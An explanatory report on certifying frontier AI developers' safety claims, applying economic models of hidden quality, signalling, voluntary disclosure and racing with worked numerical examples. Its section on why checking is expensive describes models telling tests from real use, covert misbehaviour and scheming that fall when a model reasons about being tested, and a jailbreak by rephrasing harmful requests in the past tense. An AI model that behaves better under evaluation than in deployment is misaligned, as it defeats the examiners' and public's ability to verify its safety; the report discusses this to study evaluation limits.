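# Safety Certification for AI Developers When Safety Claims Are Hard to Verify

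## Safety claims that outsiders cannot check, and three kinds of scheme

In safety certification, an outside body examines a product, or the firm that makes it, and vouches for the result to people who cannot examine it themselves. Laboratories do this for electrical goods, and accountants do it for company books. Since at least 2020, researchers have proposed something similar for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

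Those companies publish claims about the safety of what they sell. Customers, insurers and governments would like to rely on these claims, but mostly have to take them on trust. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and now runs an institute that campaigns for outside audits, complained in January 2026 that the companies "kind of write their own rules", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. This is a problem of incentives as much as information, because safety work costs money and delays releases. A developer that does it may look exactly like one that does not to outsiders, and so may earn nothing from the spending.

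### What a safety claim contains

A developer's case that a model is safe usually consists of several claims, spread across a system card (the document a developer publishes alongside a new model) and company policies. Test results are the most visible part. Developers test what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack, and how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users. They also use red teams, which are people or programs that attack the system to find its weaknesses. Other claims describe safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring to catch misuse after release. The rest cover how well the company protects the model from theft, who decides on a release, and what the company has promised to do if a test finds a dangerous capability. Twelve companies published or updated such promises in 2025, according to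 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

Some of these items are much easier to check than others. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and argument can bear on. "The model refused 98 of these 100 requests" fits the definition well, and anyone with the requests and access to the model can repeat the count. "The model is safe to release" is harder to check because it depends on that count, dozens of others, and a judgement about what the counts leave out.

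*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of risk that an examiner should assess: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It says the examiner should look at the whole company, because a model can do damage even if the company only uses it internally.

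### Why checking is expensive

Access is the most obvious obstacle. Brundage and colleagues surveyed current practice and found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators could only send prompts and read the answers, as an ordinary customer can. A few government institutes and private groups saw more, but under confidential contracts that left the developer with considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the findings. The leading companies also hold internal models that are more capable than anything they have released. An outsider cannot get around this by building a copy, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Some of the secrecy is justified, because developers have trade secrets to protect and a detailed account of how somemight misuse a model could help that person do it.

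Outsiders who are given access to safety material still need the expertise to understand it. Governments struggle to hire and keep people with that expertise, and private buyers seem no better placed. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 27% believed they had in-house expertise and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small and the paper argues for certification, so the percentages deserve little weight on their own. Still, one would expect a gap between valuing these practices and being able to assess them in a field this young.

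Tests also cover only part of the risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in use. In one study they review, researchers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. In another, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Test results go out of date quickly, because a developer can change the model or the software around it a week after the examiner has left, and companies often do so without inviting the examiner back.

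The obstacle with the least precedent in other industries is that a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The study asked the models directly, so the scores measure their ability to tell tests from real use, but not whether they do so unprompted or act on it.

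There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) cite experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour rose when the experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and fell when they introduced reasoning about being tested. They stress that this does not require awareness in any philosophical sense, because the test setting is an input that affects the output like any other.

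They also prove a small result about the limits of average scores. If one model behaves well in every test-like setting and badly in every ordinary one, and another behaves well half the time in both, each scores one half when averaged over an equal mix of the two settings. More averaging cannot distinguish them, so the examiner has to measure each setting separately. In their example, which uses invented numbers, a developer claims that its model schemes in at most 10% of real cases, and the model schemes in 5% of test cases. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate is 25%, well above the claimed limit.

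Developers know about the difficulty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of the Beam model, compares how often the model said it was being tested in safety evaluations and in normal use. The reported rates were similar, except on a test of attempts to break the safeguards. The developer concedes that a model may pick up on cues that it is being tested without saying so.

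Outsiders can check some safety claims, but doing so is expensive. British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found faults that the developers then fixed. Greater confidence costs more. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance, from limited testing that relies on the company's word to an audit that could rule out serious deception by the company. They judge the top two levels infeasible for now, however much a developer is willing to pay.

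### Hidden quality, and what economists have made of it

Most of the vocabulary for markets in which the seller knows more than the buyer comes from two or three papers of the 1970s. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of second-hand cars. An owner learns over time whether the car is good, but a buyer cannot tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which gives owners of good cars a reason to keep them.

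In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at any price p in that range, only owners of cars worth less than p will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2 and is worth only three-quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys. This process, in which a price that suits the average seller drives away sellers of better cars, is called **adverse selection**. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in AI, where a careful developer pays for safety work and a less careful one can make similar claims while spending less.

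**Moral hazard** arises when people have a reason to cut effort that others cannot observe. It concerns hidden conduct, whereas the owners in Akerlof's model do not choose the quality of their cars. A developer might win a government contract on the strength of its monitoring team and then halve the team. Both problems arise in AI safety, because some developers can make a system safe more cheaply than others (a hidden characteristic) and each decides whether to do it (a hidden action).

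Buyers can judge a car by driving it, but there are some products they can't judge reliably even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called these **credence goods**, as Dulleck recounts in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Economists had already distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge by inspection, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge after drinking it. The standard example of a credence good is a car repair, because the owner drives away in a working car and still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

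Buyers cannot judge much of AI safety even after using a model. A bank that has run a model for a year without incident has learned that it answers customers politely, but very little about whether it would help a competent attacker or whether someone could have stolen it. A year without incident doesn't show whether a rare failure is impossible or just hasn't happened yet. Ordinary reliability is more like the quality of wine, which buyers can judge from experience, so repeat custom may partly substitute for a certificate.

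One solution is **signalling**, in which the better seller does something that the worse seller would find too expensive to copy. Michael Spence modelled this in 1973 using education and jobs, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) explains his model clearly. Employers cannot see which applicants are productive. Education takes productive people less effort or time, and Spence assumed for the sake of argument that it teaches them nothing useful. If employers pay more to anyone above a certain level of schooling, and the level is well chosen, productive applicants will find it worth reaching and the others will not. This works only if the cost of the signal differs enough between the two groups.

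A press release fails the condition because a safe developer and an unsafe one can issue it equally easily. Inviting hostile outside testers and promising to publish whatever they find comes closer to meeting it, because a safe developer loses some staff time while an unsafe one risks a public failure. That difference shrinks if the testers cannot find the fault in the unsafe developer's system.

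In a **separating equilibrium**, safe and unsafe developers behave differently, outsiders can tell them apart, and no developer would gain by switching. In a **pooling equilibrium**, all developers behave alike and outsiders cannot tell them apart. Spence's model allows both. If employers expect schooling to reveal nothing, they pay everyone the average wage, so nobody goes to school and employers see no evidence that would change their expectation.

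### Three kinds of scheme

The designers of a scheme to reward safety must decide who has to take part, how thoroughly to check claims, and what happens to a developer whose claims turn out to be false.

A **club** is a voluntary scheme that sets a standard, checks its members against it, and gives them a benefit that it can deny to non-members, such as a mark that buyers trust. Its sanction is expulsion, which is only as severe as the benefit is valuable.

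A **loose label** is also voluntary, but its checks are weak or absent, so a developer can get the label without earning it. Even a well-meant questionnaire that developers fill in about themselves would qualify. Few developers are caught because hardly anyone is checking, and one that is caught loses a label that its rivals keep.

Under **mandatory reporting**, the law requires every developer it covers to report on its safety work. It may also require audits or penalize missing or false reports. A government's main advantage over a club is that developers cannot avoid the duty by declining to join.

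Real schemes can move between these types or combine them. A club that stops inspecting its members becomes a loose label, even if its charter requires inspections. A law that accepts self-declarations without checking them covers every developer but is no more accurate than a questionnaire. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make parts of it a legal requirement.

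### A running example

Comparing the schemes is easier with numbers. The ones below are illustrative, in millions of dollars, and are not estimates.

Suppose there are many developers, each with one system to sell. A developer can make its system safe by paying a cost c, which includes the revenue it loses to delay. Costs are spread evenly across developers from 0 to 200, so a quarter of them could make their systems safe for less than 50. Each developer knows its own c. Buyers know the range of costs and what each developer claims, but not the developer's c or whether it paid to make its system safe.

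Buyers would pay 100 more for a system they knew to be safe than for one they knew to be unsafe. When they are unsure, the extra amount they will pay is proportional to the probability that the system is safe. If they believe that half the developers making a claim have invested in safety, the claim is worth 50 to each developer that makes it. A safe system also prevents harm worth 50 to people who are neither its buyer nor its developer, but buyers pay nothing for this benefit. For example, victims of faked intimate images are seldom customers of the company whose model produced the images.

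| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Safety investment | What a developer spends, in money and delay, to make its system safe | Evenly spread, 0 to 200 |
| v | Safety premium | Extra amount buyers would pay for a system they knew to be safe | 100 |
| e | External benefit | Harm to outsiders that a safe system averts | 50 |
| k | Certification cost | What an applicant pays for an examination, whether or not it passes | Depends on the scheme |
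| φ | False-pass rate | Probability that an unsafe applicant passes | Between 0 and 1 |

A developer that claims or seeks safety status without making the investment is a **shirker**. The examination catches every shirker that applies when φ is 0 and none when φ is 1. Safe applicants always pass. The cost k represents staff and computing time that the examination uses up, so it is a loss to society as well as to the applicant.

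The example assumes that a system is either safe or unsafe and that the investment always succeeds. Neither assumption is true of any real system. The example also treats φ as a fixed property of the examination, but in practice φ depends partly on the model being examined. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, φ goes up, even if its developer hasn't tried to cheat.

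## Why developers underinvest when no scheme exists

Without a scheme, no developer in the running example invests in safety, although for three-quarters of them the investment would be worth more to society than it costs. This is partly because buyers cannot tell which systems are safe, and partly because nobody pays developers for protecting outsiders, and a certificate can help only with buyers' lack of information.

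### Two gaps in the running example

Society gains whenever a developer makes its system safe for less than 150, the sum of the safety premium (100) and the external benefit (50). Costs are spread evenly from 0 to 200, so 75% of developers should invest.

If buyers could see for free which systems were safe, they would pay 100 more for those systems. The half of developers with costs up to 100 would then invest. A developer with a cost of 120 would not, because it would spend 120 to earn 100. The difference between 75% and 50% is the **external-harm gap**.

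If buyers cannot tell whether a system is safe, developers will not make even the cheapest safety investments. Suppose buyers think that half of all safety claims are true, so that making a claim earns a developer 50. A developer that could make its system safe for 10 earns the 50 whether or not it invests, so it keeps the 10. The same reasoning applies to every other developer, whatever buyers believe. Buyers can work this out too, so they pay nothing for claims and nobody invests. The fall from 50% to zero is the **information gap**.

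| Situation | Who invests | Share of developers | Net gain to society, averaged over all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot see safety | Nobody | 0% | 0 |
| Buyers see safety for free | Those with c up to 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Efficient rule | Those with c up to 150 | 75% | 56.25 |

The last column gives the average gain across all developers. When half of developers invest, their average cost is 50 and each creates benefits of 150, so the average gain is 100 per investing developer, or 50 across all developers. Under the efficient rule, three-quarters invest at an average cost of 75, so the average gain is 75 per investing developer, or 56.25 across all developers.

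On these numbers, the information gap accounts for most of the loss. The external-harm gap accounts for only 6.25, because the developers it discourages are the ones for whom safety is expensive and barely worthwhile. This result depends on setting the external benefit at 50. If a safe system saved outsiders 300, every developer ought to invest, but only half would, even if buyers could see how safe each system was. The loss from the external-harm gap would then be 125 of a possible 300. If the main danger from AI is a disaster affecting people who never bought the product, the external-harm gap is likely to matter much more than it does in the table.

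A perfect and free certificate would move developers from the first row of the table to the second. The developer with a cost of 120 still would not invest, because buyers would pay only 100. To reach the last row, someone must pay developers for the external benefit or charge them for the harm. If the law made developers pay for that harm, those with costs up to 50 would invest even if buyers remained completely uninformed, and those with costs up to 150 would invest if buyers were informed as well.

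### When only some buyers can read the certificate

The example assumes that buyers understand whatever they are shown. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) drops that assumption. The paper is a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but its model is simple enough to check by hand.

Two firms compete for users who differ in which product they find more convenient. Each firm chooses between a low-quality model and a high-quality one, which makes fewer errors but is slower, costs more to run and takes money to develop. A firm that chooses high quality decides how much to spend on certification, and then both firms set prices. The certificate is always truthful, but only some users can understand it, and the rest choose on price and speed. Spending more on certification increases the share of users who understand it.

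As an invented example, suppose that better reliability is worth 10 to each user, that slower speed lowers the model's value to each user by 1, and that serving each user costs the firm an extra 2. Suppose also that three users in ten can read the certificate, and that more spending on certification would not change that share. Averaged over all users, the reliability then appears to be worth 3. The slower speed and higher running cost cancel this out, so before development costs, the high-quality firm earns exactly what it would have earned with a low-quality model. It therefore has no reason to develop the better model, however little development costs.

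Society would still gain 7 for each user of the better model, including those who could not read the certificate. The high-quality firm would serve half the market, so developing the better model would be worthwhile for society at any cost below 3.5 per user across the whole market. Zhang and colleagues call this range of costs a quality trap. Within it, the only stable outcome is for both firms to sell low quality, although welfare would be higher if one sold high quality.

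The paper's explanation for the trap, users' limited understanding, is not quite complete even in its own model. Suppose the numbers stay the same, but every user reads the certificate and the users most attached to one product would need a saving of 10 to switch to the other. The formulas then imply that a firm would pay up to about 2.6 per user to develop the better model, while having one such firm would be worth about 4.2. Competition on price leaves users with part of the gain, so the firm still doesn't collect the full value of what it makes.

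In the running example, if three buyers in ten could read a truthful certificate and the rest ignored it, the premium would average about 30 instead of 100, and only 15% of developers would invest. A certificate's legibility therefore matters as well as its accuracy.

The model probably exaggerates the problem in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues leave out what buyers infer when a developer discloses nothing. A buyer who cannot follow an audit report may still pay more for a product that has one, or become suspicious of a product that doesn't. These inferences may or may not be enough to make developers disclose without a scheme. But the model also leaves out harm to outsiders, so the external-harm gap would add to the underinvestment it predicts.

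### Who gets paid for a safer model

Many AI developers sell their models to other businesses, which build products on them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows that such a developer may underinvest in safety even when its customers value safety and can see how much it has spent.

In Tsoy's model, several competing firms use one provider's AI. His example is travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so agencies want a safer AI. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency can then add its own safety training before they all compete for customers.

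The provider pays for safety before it negotiates with the agencies. The fee then divides the gain from using the model between the provider and the agency, so a provider with half the bargaining power bears the whole cost of extra safety but receives only half of what it is worth to the agency. Suppose the agencies pay subscription fees and also do some training, and the provider has to collect four times as much safety data to double its usefulness to them. Tsoy's formulas imply that a provider with half the bargaining power would then collect only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone.

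The result is only that the provider may underinvest. Its training helps every agency at once, so a provider with many customers has a strong incentive to train more, and can train so much that the agencies stop training altogether.

This problem does not arise in the running example because the developer keeps the entire safety premium. If bargaining left the developer with half, only developers with costs up to 50 would invest, even if safety were perfectly visible.

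The agencies have the opposite tendency, because competition can push them to spend more on safety than is good for the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can expand and take business from the others. If five agencies offer services that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), about four-sevenths of what one agency gains by cutting its costs comes out of the profits of the other four. A cartel maximising total profit would not count that part as a gain, so it would invest less.

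It would be wrong to conclude from this that they spend too much. With the same numbers, the agencies still invest less than would maximise profits and consumer benefits together, and that calculation doesn't yet count harm to consumers from accidents. Fiercer competition can also reduce total safety investment by squeezing the profits that safety would protect. (Some earlier work found that weak rules could reduce it too, which does not happen in this model.)

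Tsoy's model covers less serious errors that become steadily rarer as firms add training data, and whose costs fall on the firms using the AI. It excludes catastrophic risk. Market pressure plausibly does a good deal to encourage safety against the errors it covers, but Tsoy's model gives no reason to expect the same for faults that mainly hurt people outside those firms.

### What racing adds

One drawback of safety work is delay, which hurts a developer more when a rival is about to launch. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a catastrophe. In the model, if the same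 total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school's account of the paper, that firms do this because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they had joined the race.

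To illustrate with invented numbers again, suppose that a catastrophe would cost a firm 1,000 and that its rivals have a 20% chance of causing one. If the firm stays out of the race, its expected payoff is −200. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 22%, but the firm also gets a 30% chance of a prize worth 100, so its expected payoff is −220 + 30, or −190. The firm therefore does better by joining, even though it would pay up to 190 to prevent the race altogether.

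The 20% risk from rivals is the same in both calculations, so it doesn't affect the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case in which the whole risk term cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy, so making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race. But a firm whose own carelessness noticeably raised the risk would have some reason to hold back.

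The claim that more firms make the race more dangerous also depends on the model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, reaches the opposite result. In its model, players choose how far to push an unsafe activity, and everyone's survival is threatened if they cross a threshold that none of them knows. The danger requires at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players *less* reckless. Both models find that rivalry creates danger, so I would put more weight on that finding than on any prediction about the number of rivals.

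*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms launch, rather than how much they spend. Two firms each have a system that may be unsafe. Each can launch now, which reveals whether its system is safe, or test privately and launch later. A firm that launches first keeps more than half of the market if its rival follows. The two systems' risks may be correlated, since developers build their systems in similar ways.

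Suppose two firms are each developing an AI system. A safe system earns its firm 100 per period, an unsafe one costs it 100, and 55% of systems are unsafe, so launching now loses 10 on average. Private testing would reveal any fault, so the firms would earn the most in total by waiting. But a firm that launches first keeps 80% of the later market instead of 50% if both systems turn out to be safe. If the two systems are always safe or unsafe together, this happens 45% of the time, and the head start is worth 13.5 on average. That exceeds the loss of 10, so both firms launch early, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

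If the risks are independent, both systems are safe only about 20% of the time and the head start is worth about 6. Neither firm would launch early alone. But if one does, the other joins, because it would share the early market and lose only 5 by doing so. The outcomes where both firms wait and where both rush are therefore both stable, and fear of missing out can determine which happens.

Competition can also make firms launch later than would maximize their joint profits. When private tests are poor and the risks are closely correlated, each firm would like the other to launch first and find out whether the technology is safe. This result depends on a firm being able to stop the harm by withdrawing an unsafe system, which would not be possible in a catastrophe of the kind in the AGI race models.

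Racing also complicates the split between the two gaps. The running example counts all of a developer's safety cost as a loss to society, but sales that go to a rival during a delay are mostly a transfer between firms. A developer may therefore reject an investment that costs it 120 when the cost to society is only 80. Visible safety might ease this problem but does not remove it. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm could convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. An outside examiner could help make that commitment believable, which would be a benefit of certification beyond the premium buyers pay.

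### Do reputation and enterprise buyers already reward safety?

One might object that this underrates the market's incentives for safety. Developers want to stay in business for years, and a public failure could seriously harm their business. Zhang and colleagues note that enterprise buyers often demand vendor audits or certification before they buy. In Tsoy's model, a provider profits from safety through higher fees even if accidents never damage its own reputation.

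The incentive from reputation depends on how often buyers notice that a system is unsafe. Suppose a developer expects to earn the full premium of 100 in each of the next five years, unless an early failure destroys its reputation, so it has 500 at stake. If an unsafe system has a 10% chance of failing visibly, skipping the safety investment costs the developer 50 on average. The quarter of developers whose investment would cost 50 or less will therefore invest, even without a certificate. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 5 and only 2.5% of developers invest. These shares of developers are overestimates, because buyers who knew how many developers were skipping the investment would not pay the full 100.

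So reputation does little about the rare or hidden faults that make safety a credence good.

Enterprise buyers are a more serious objection. A bank with its own security staff can interpret a certificate, and if most of a developer's revenue comes from such customers, the quality trap shrinks. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Tsoy estimates from actual prices how much extra these customers pay for safety, so we cannot tell from their models how far this has already happened. But a bank that insists on an audit before buying is using a form of certification, so its behaviour is evidence that buyers will pay for verified safety, not that they can do without verification.

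Developers' requests for regulation are a weaker sign that the market doesn't fully reward safety. In the UChicago Harris account, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may support common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to cut safety to keep up. A firm that the market already rewarded for being safer than its rivals would have less reason to want those rivals held to the same standard. But firms can also support regulation for other reasons, such as making it harder for newcomers to enter the market.

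Even a well-informed enterprise buyer mostly pays for protection against faults that could hurt its own business. A travel agency will pay to stop its chatbot from giving customers bad legal advice. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to break into a hospital's computers.

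## What developers disclose when disclosure is voluntary

A developer with a safe system could publish its evidence and hope that buyers will think worse of rivals that publish nothing. In the simplest theory of voluntary disclosure, this pressure leads every firm but the worst to reveal what it knows, without any law or certificate. AI developers reveal much less than this theory predicts. The reasons matter because making safety claims easier to prove would remove only some of the obstacles to disclosure.

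### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can say nothing, or something vague such as "at least six", but cannot get away with lying because anyone can open the box later and count.

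If a seller says a box holds "at least six" items, a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so might as well put the true number on every box. Grossman chose a monopolist with no repeat customers because that seller has the most to gain from misleading people.

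Suppose that many firms sell products whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be, and that proving quality is free. (Quality is fixed here, unlike in the running example, where developers choose whether to invest.) If every firm stays silent, buyers pay each one 50, so firms with quality above 50 earn more by disclosing. Buyers then know that the silent firms lie between 0 and 50 and pay them only 25, so firms above 25 disclose too. The price paid to silent firms falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and keeps falling until only the worst firm has no reason to disclose. Economists call this **unravelling**.

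*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a buyer and a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer should assume that the missing facts are very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. On these assumptions, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

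The assumptions are demanding. Disclosure must be free and verifiable, buyers must know that the firm has the information, and they must draw the right conclusion when the firm discloses nothing. A count of refused requests is a little like the count of apples in one of Grossman's examples, which a buyer can check. The claim that a model is "safe to release" is closer to his example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify, mainly because the doctor hasn't explained what "best" means.

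For voluntary disclosure to work well, buyers must also agree on which products are better. *Private disclosure* (de Meza, 1984) showed that even a truthful seller may reveal too little when buyers rank products differently. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question about malware might suit a school but frustrate a security firm. If its developer doesn't disclose the refusal rate, the school may suspect that it is low, while the security firm may suspect that it is high.

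### When proof costs money

Unravelling stops early if disclosure is expensive. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) studies this case, and Robert Verrecchia modelled it in 1983. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) uses Verrecchia's model as its benchmark.

Suppose verification costs 20 in the example where quality ranges from 0 to 100. A firm with some quality t will be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If it discloses, it keeps t − 20. If it stays silent, buyers pay it the average quality of the silent firms, t/2. The two are equal when t is 40, so the 40% of firms below that level stay silent and receive 20 each, while the other 60% pay for verification. The cutoff is always twice the verification cost, so a cost of 30 would silence 60% of firms, and at a cost of 50 or more almost no firms disclose.

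Jovanovic concluded that the market produces too much disclosure and that the government should subsidize firms that sell without disclosing. In the example, a firm with quality 55 keeps 35 after paying for proof, although it would have received 50 if no firm had disclosed. It pays for proof because other firms' disclosures have lowered the price buyers offer a silent firm to 20. Disclosure shifts money from worse firms to better ones but leaves average quality at 50, so the verification spending, an average of 12 per firm across the market, is wasted. A subsidy of 10 for each silent firm would raise the cutoff for disclosure from 40 to 60 and reduce the waste.

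This isn't good advice for AI safety. Jovanovic warned that the results seemed to depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that firms cannot misrepresent their quality. Proof is also pure waste in the example only because quality is fixed. An AI developer can choose whether to make its system safe, and it has more reason to do so if it can prove the result.

Disclosure has drawbacks beyond the examiner's fee. Bertomeu and colleagues also count the damage that competitors, regulators or other opponents can do with what a firm publishes. For an AI developer, those opponents include attackers.

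### Firms that may never have looked

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Buyers of an AI model often don't know which tests its developer has run, so a developer with a bad result can stay silent and look like one that has no result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this uncertainty can prevent full disclosure even when proof is free.

Suppose that half of the firms in the example have never tested their products, and that buyers cannot tell which half. The untested products have an average quality of 50, which raises the price buyers will pay when a firm discloses nothing. That price settles at about 41, and every tested firm with quality below 41 hides its result. About 29% of the silent firms are hiding a result, and the rest never tested. Even if only one firm in a hundred had failed to test, the worst 9% of the tested firms could still hide their results.

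Subsidizing verification would not help here, because verification is already free. A public register of which tests each firm had run would help, because the public could then tell firms that withheld their results from firms that had not tested. But the register might change which firms choose to test.

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) models a firm's decision whether to test its product. Suppose the firm does not know its own quality, tests are free, and nobody else can see whether it has run one. Testing cannot hurt the firm, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Every firm therefore tests. Buyers realize this and take silence as a sign of a bad result, so firms disclose their results after all.

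If a public register shows which firms have tested, a firm that hasn't tested receives 50, and one that has tested receives its true quality, which is also 50 on average. A firm therefore gains nothing on average from testing, and even a small testing cost would deter it. A law requiring firms to publish whatever results they have could discourage testing in the same way, unless it also required the tests.

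When tests cost money, two markets with identical costs could have very different amounts of testing, depending on what buyers expect. If buyers assume that nobody tests, they pay 50 to a firm that discloses nothing. A firm that secretly runs a test has an even chance of a result above 50, which would be worth 75 on average. Otherwise it stays silent and gets 50. The test is therefore worth 12.5 to the firm, so at a cost of 20 no firm tests and the buyers are right. If buyers instead assume that everyone tests, they pay nothing to a firm that stays silent. Each firm then gains 50 on average from a test that costs 20, so every firm tests and the buyers are right again.

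Steven Shavell argued in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) that sellers who may conceal bad news can have too much incentive to acquire information. In the paper's example, a seller profits from running a test that costs 10, even though the test improves nothing. In AI, too little testing seems the more likely problem, because a safety test can reveal a fault while the developer still has time to fix it, and part of the benefit goes to people who never bought the system.

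A company may also avoid testing because it fears that a court will treat a fault it knew about more harshly than one it never discovered. Suppose that buyers pay 50 when a firm discloses nothing and the test is free, but any result below 50 adds 30 to the firm's expected legal costs. The firm gets such a result half the time, so testing adds an average of 15 to its legal costs. This exceeds the average gain of 12.5 from testing, so the firm is better off not running the test.

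### Reports that readers misunderstand

The models so far assume that buyers correctly understand whatever a firm discloses. Bertomeu and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, a firm knows its own value and can pay to publish a verified report, but investors read the report with random error that the firm cannot predict. They apply the model to company forecasts and to environmental and social ratings, not to AI, but a long system card full of unfamiliar tests is presumably at least as easy to misread as an earnings forecast.

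Misreading helps the weakest firms that disclose, because buyers partly mistake them for better ones. In an extreme case, buyers understand nothing in the reports and notice only which firms have published one. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the firms above any cutoff are worth 50 more on average than the firms below it. Publishing costs 20, so every firm publishes to be counted in the upper group. Only 60% published when buyers could read the reports perfectly.

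Their main model replaces the even spread of quality with a bell curve, and two equilibria then appear. Suppose that average quality is 50, that about two-thirds of firms lie between 30 and 70, and that buyers again notice only who has published. The gap between the average discloser and the average silent firm is smallest, at about 32, when half of the firms disclose. The gap grows when either group shrinks to a few extreme cases.

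If disclosure costs less than 32, every firm discloses. If it costs 36, the gap equals the cost at two cutoffs. At one, only 16% of firms disclose, and they do so because disclosure marks them as exceptionally good. At the other, 84% disclose because silence would mark them as exceptionally bad.

If the cost rises to 49, the gap has to widen to match it, so the group of extreme firms has to shrink. The share of firms that disclose falls from 16% to 2% where few were disclosing. It rises from 84% to 98% where most were, because firms will pay the higher cost only if silence makes them look worse than it did before.

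However, the high-disclosure outcome looks fragile. If slightly more than 84% of firms disclosed, silence would look a little worse, the next firm down would find disclosure worth more than 36, and the process could continue until every firm disclosed. A small shock in the other direction could push the market towards 16% disclosure. If quality has a minimum and a maximum, the result also has a limit, because a high enough cost stops disclosure entirely.

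Bertomeu and colleagues offer the model as a possible explanation for mixed evidence from company reporting, where measures of disclosure costs do not consistently predict how much firms disclose. They propose ways to test this explanation, but others could fit the same evidence. For AI, the model is mostly a reason not to infer too much from the number of developers that publish safety reports. Many might publish because silence looks bad, even if readers learn little from the reports.

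### What thirteen developers published

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose about their flagship foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. This third edition of the index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and how the developer responds to problems.

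The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before. The team compiled reports on six more from public sources, using their own searches and an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then respond, and the final scores averaged almost 10 points higher than the initial ones.

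The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

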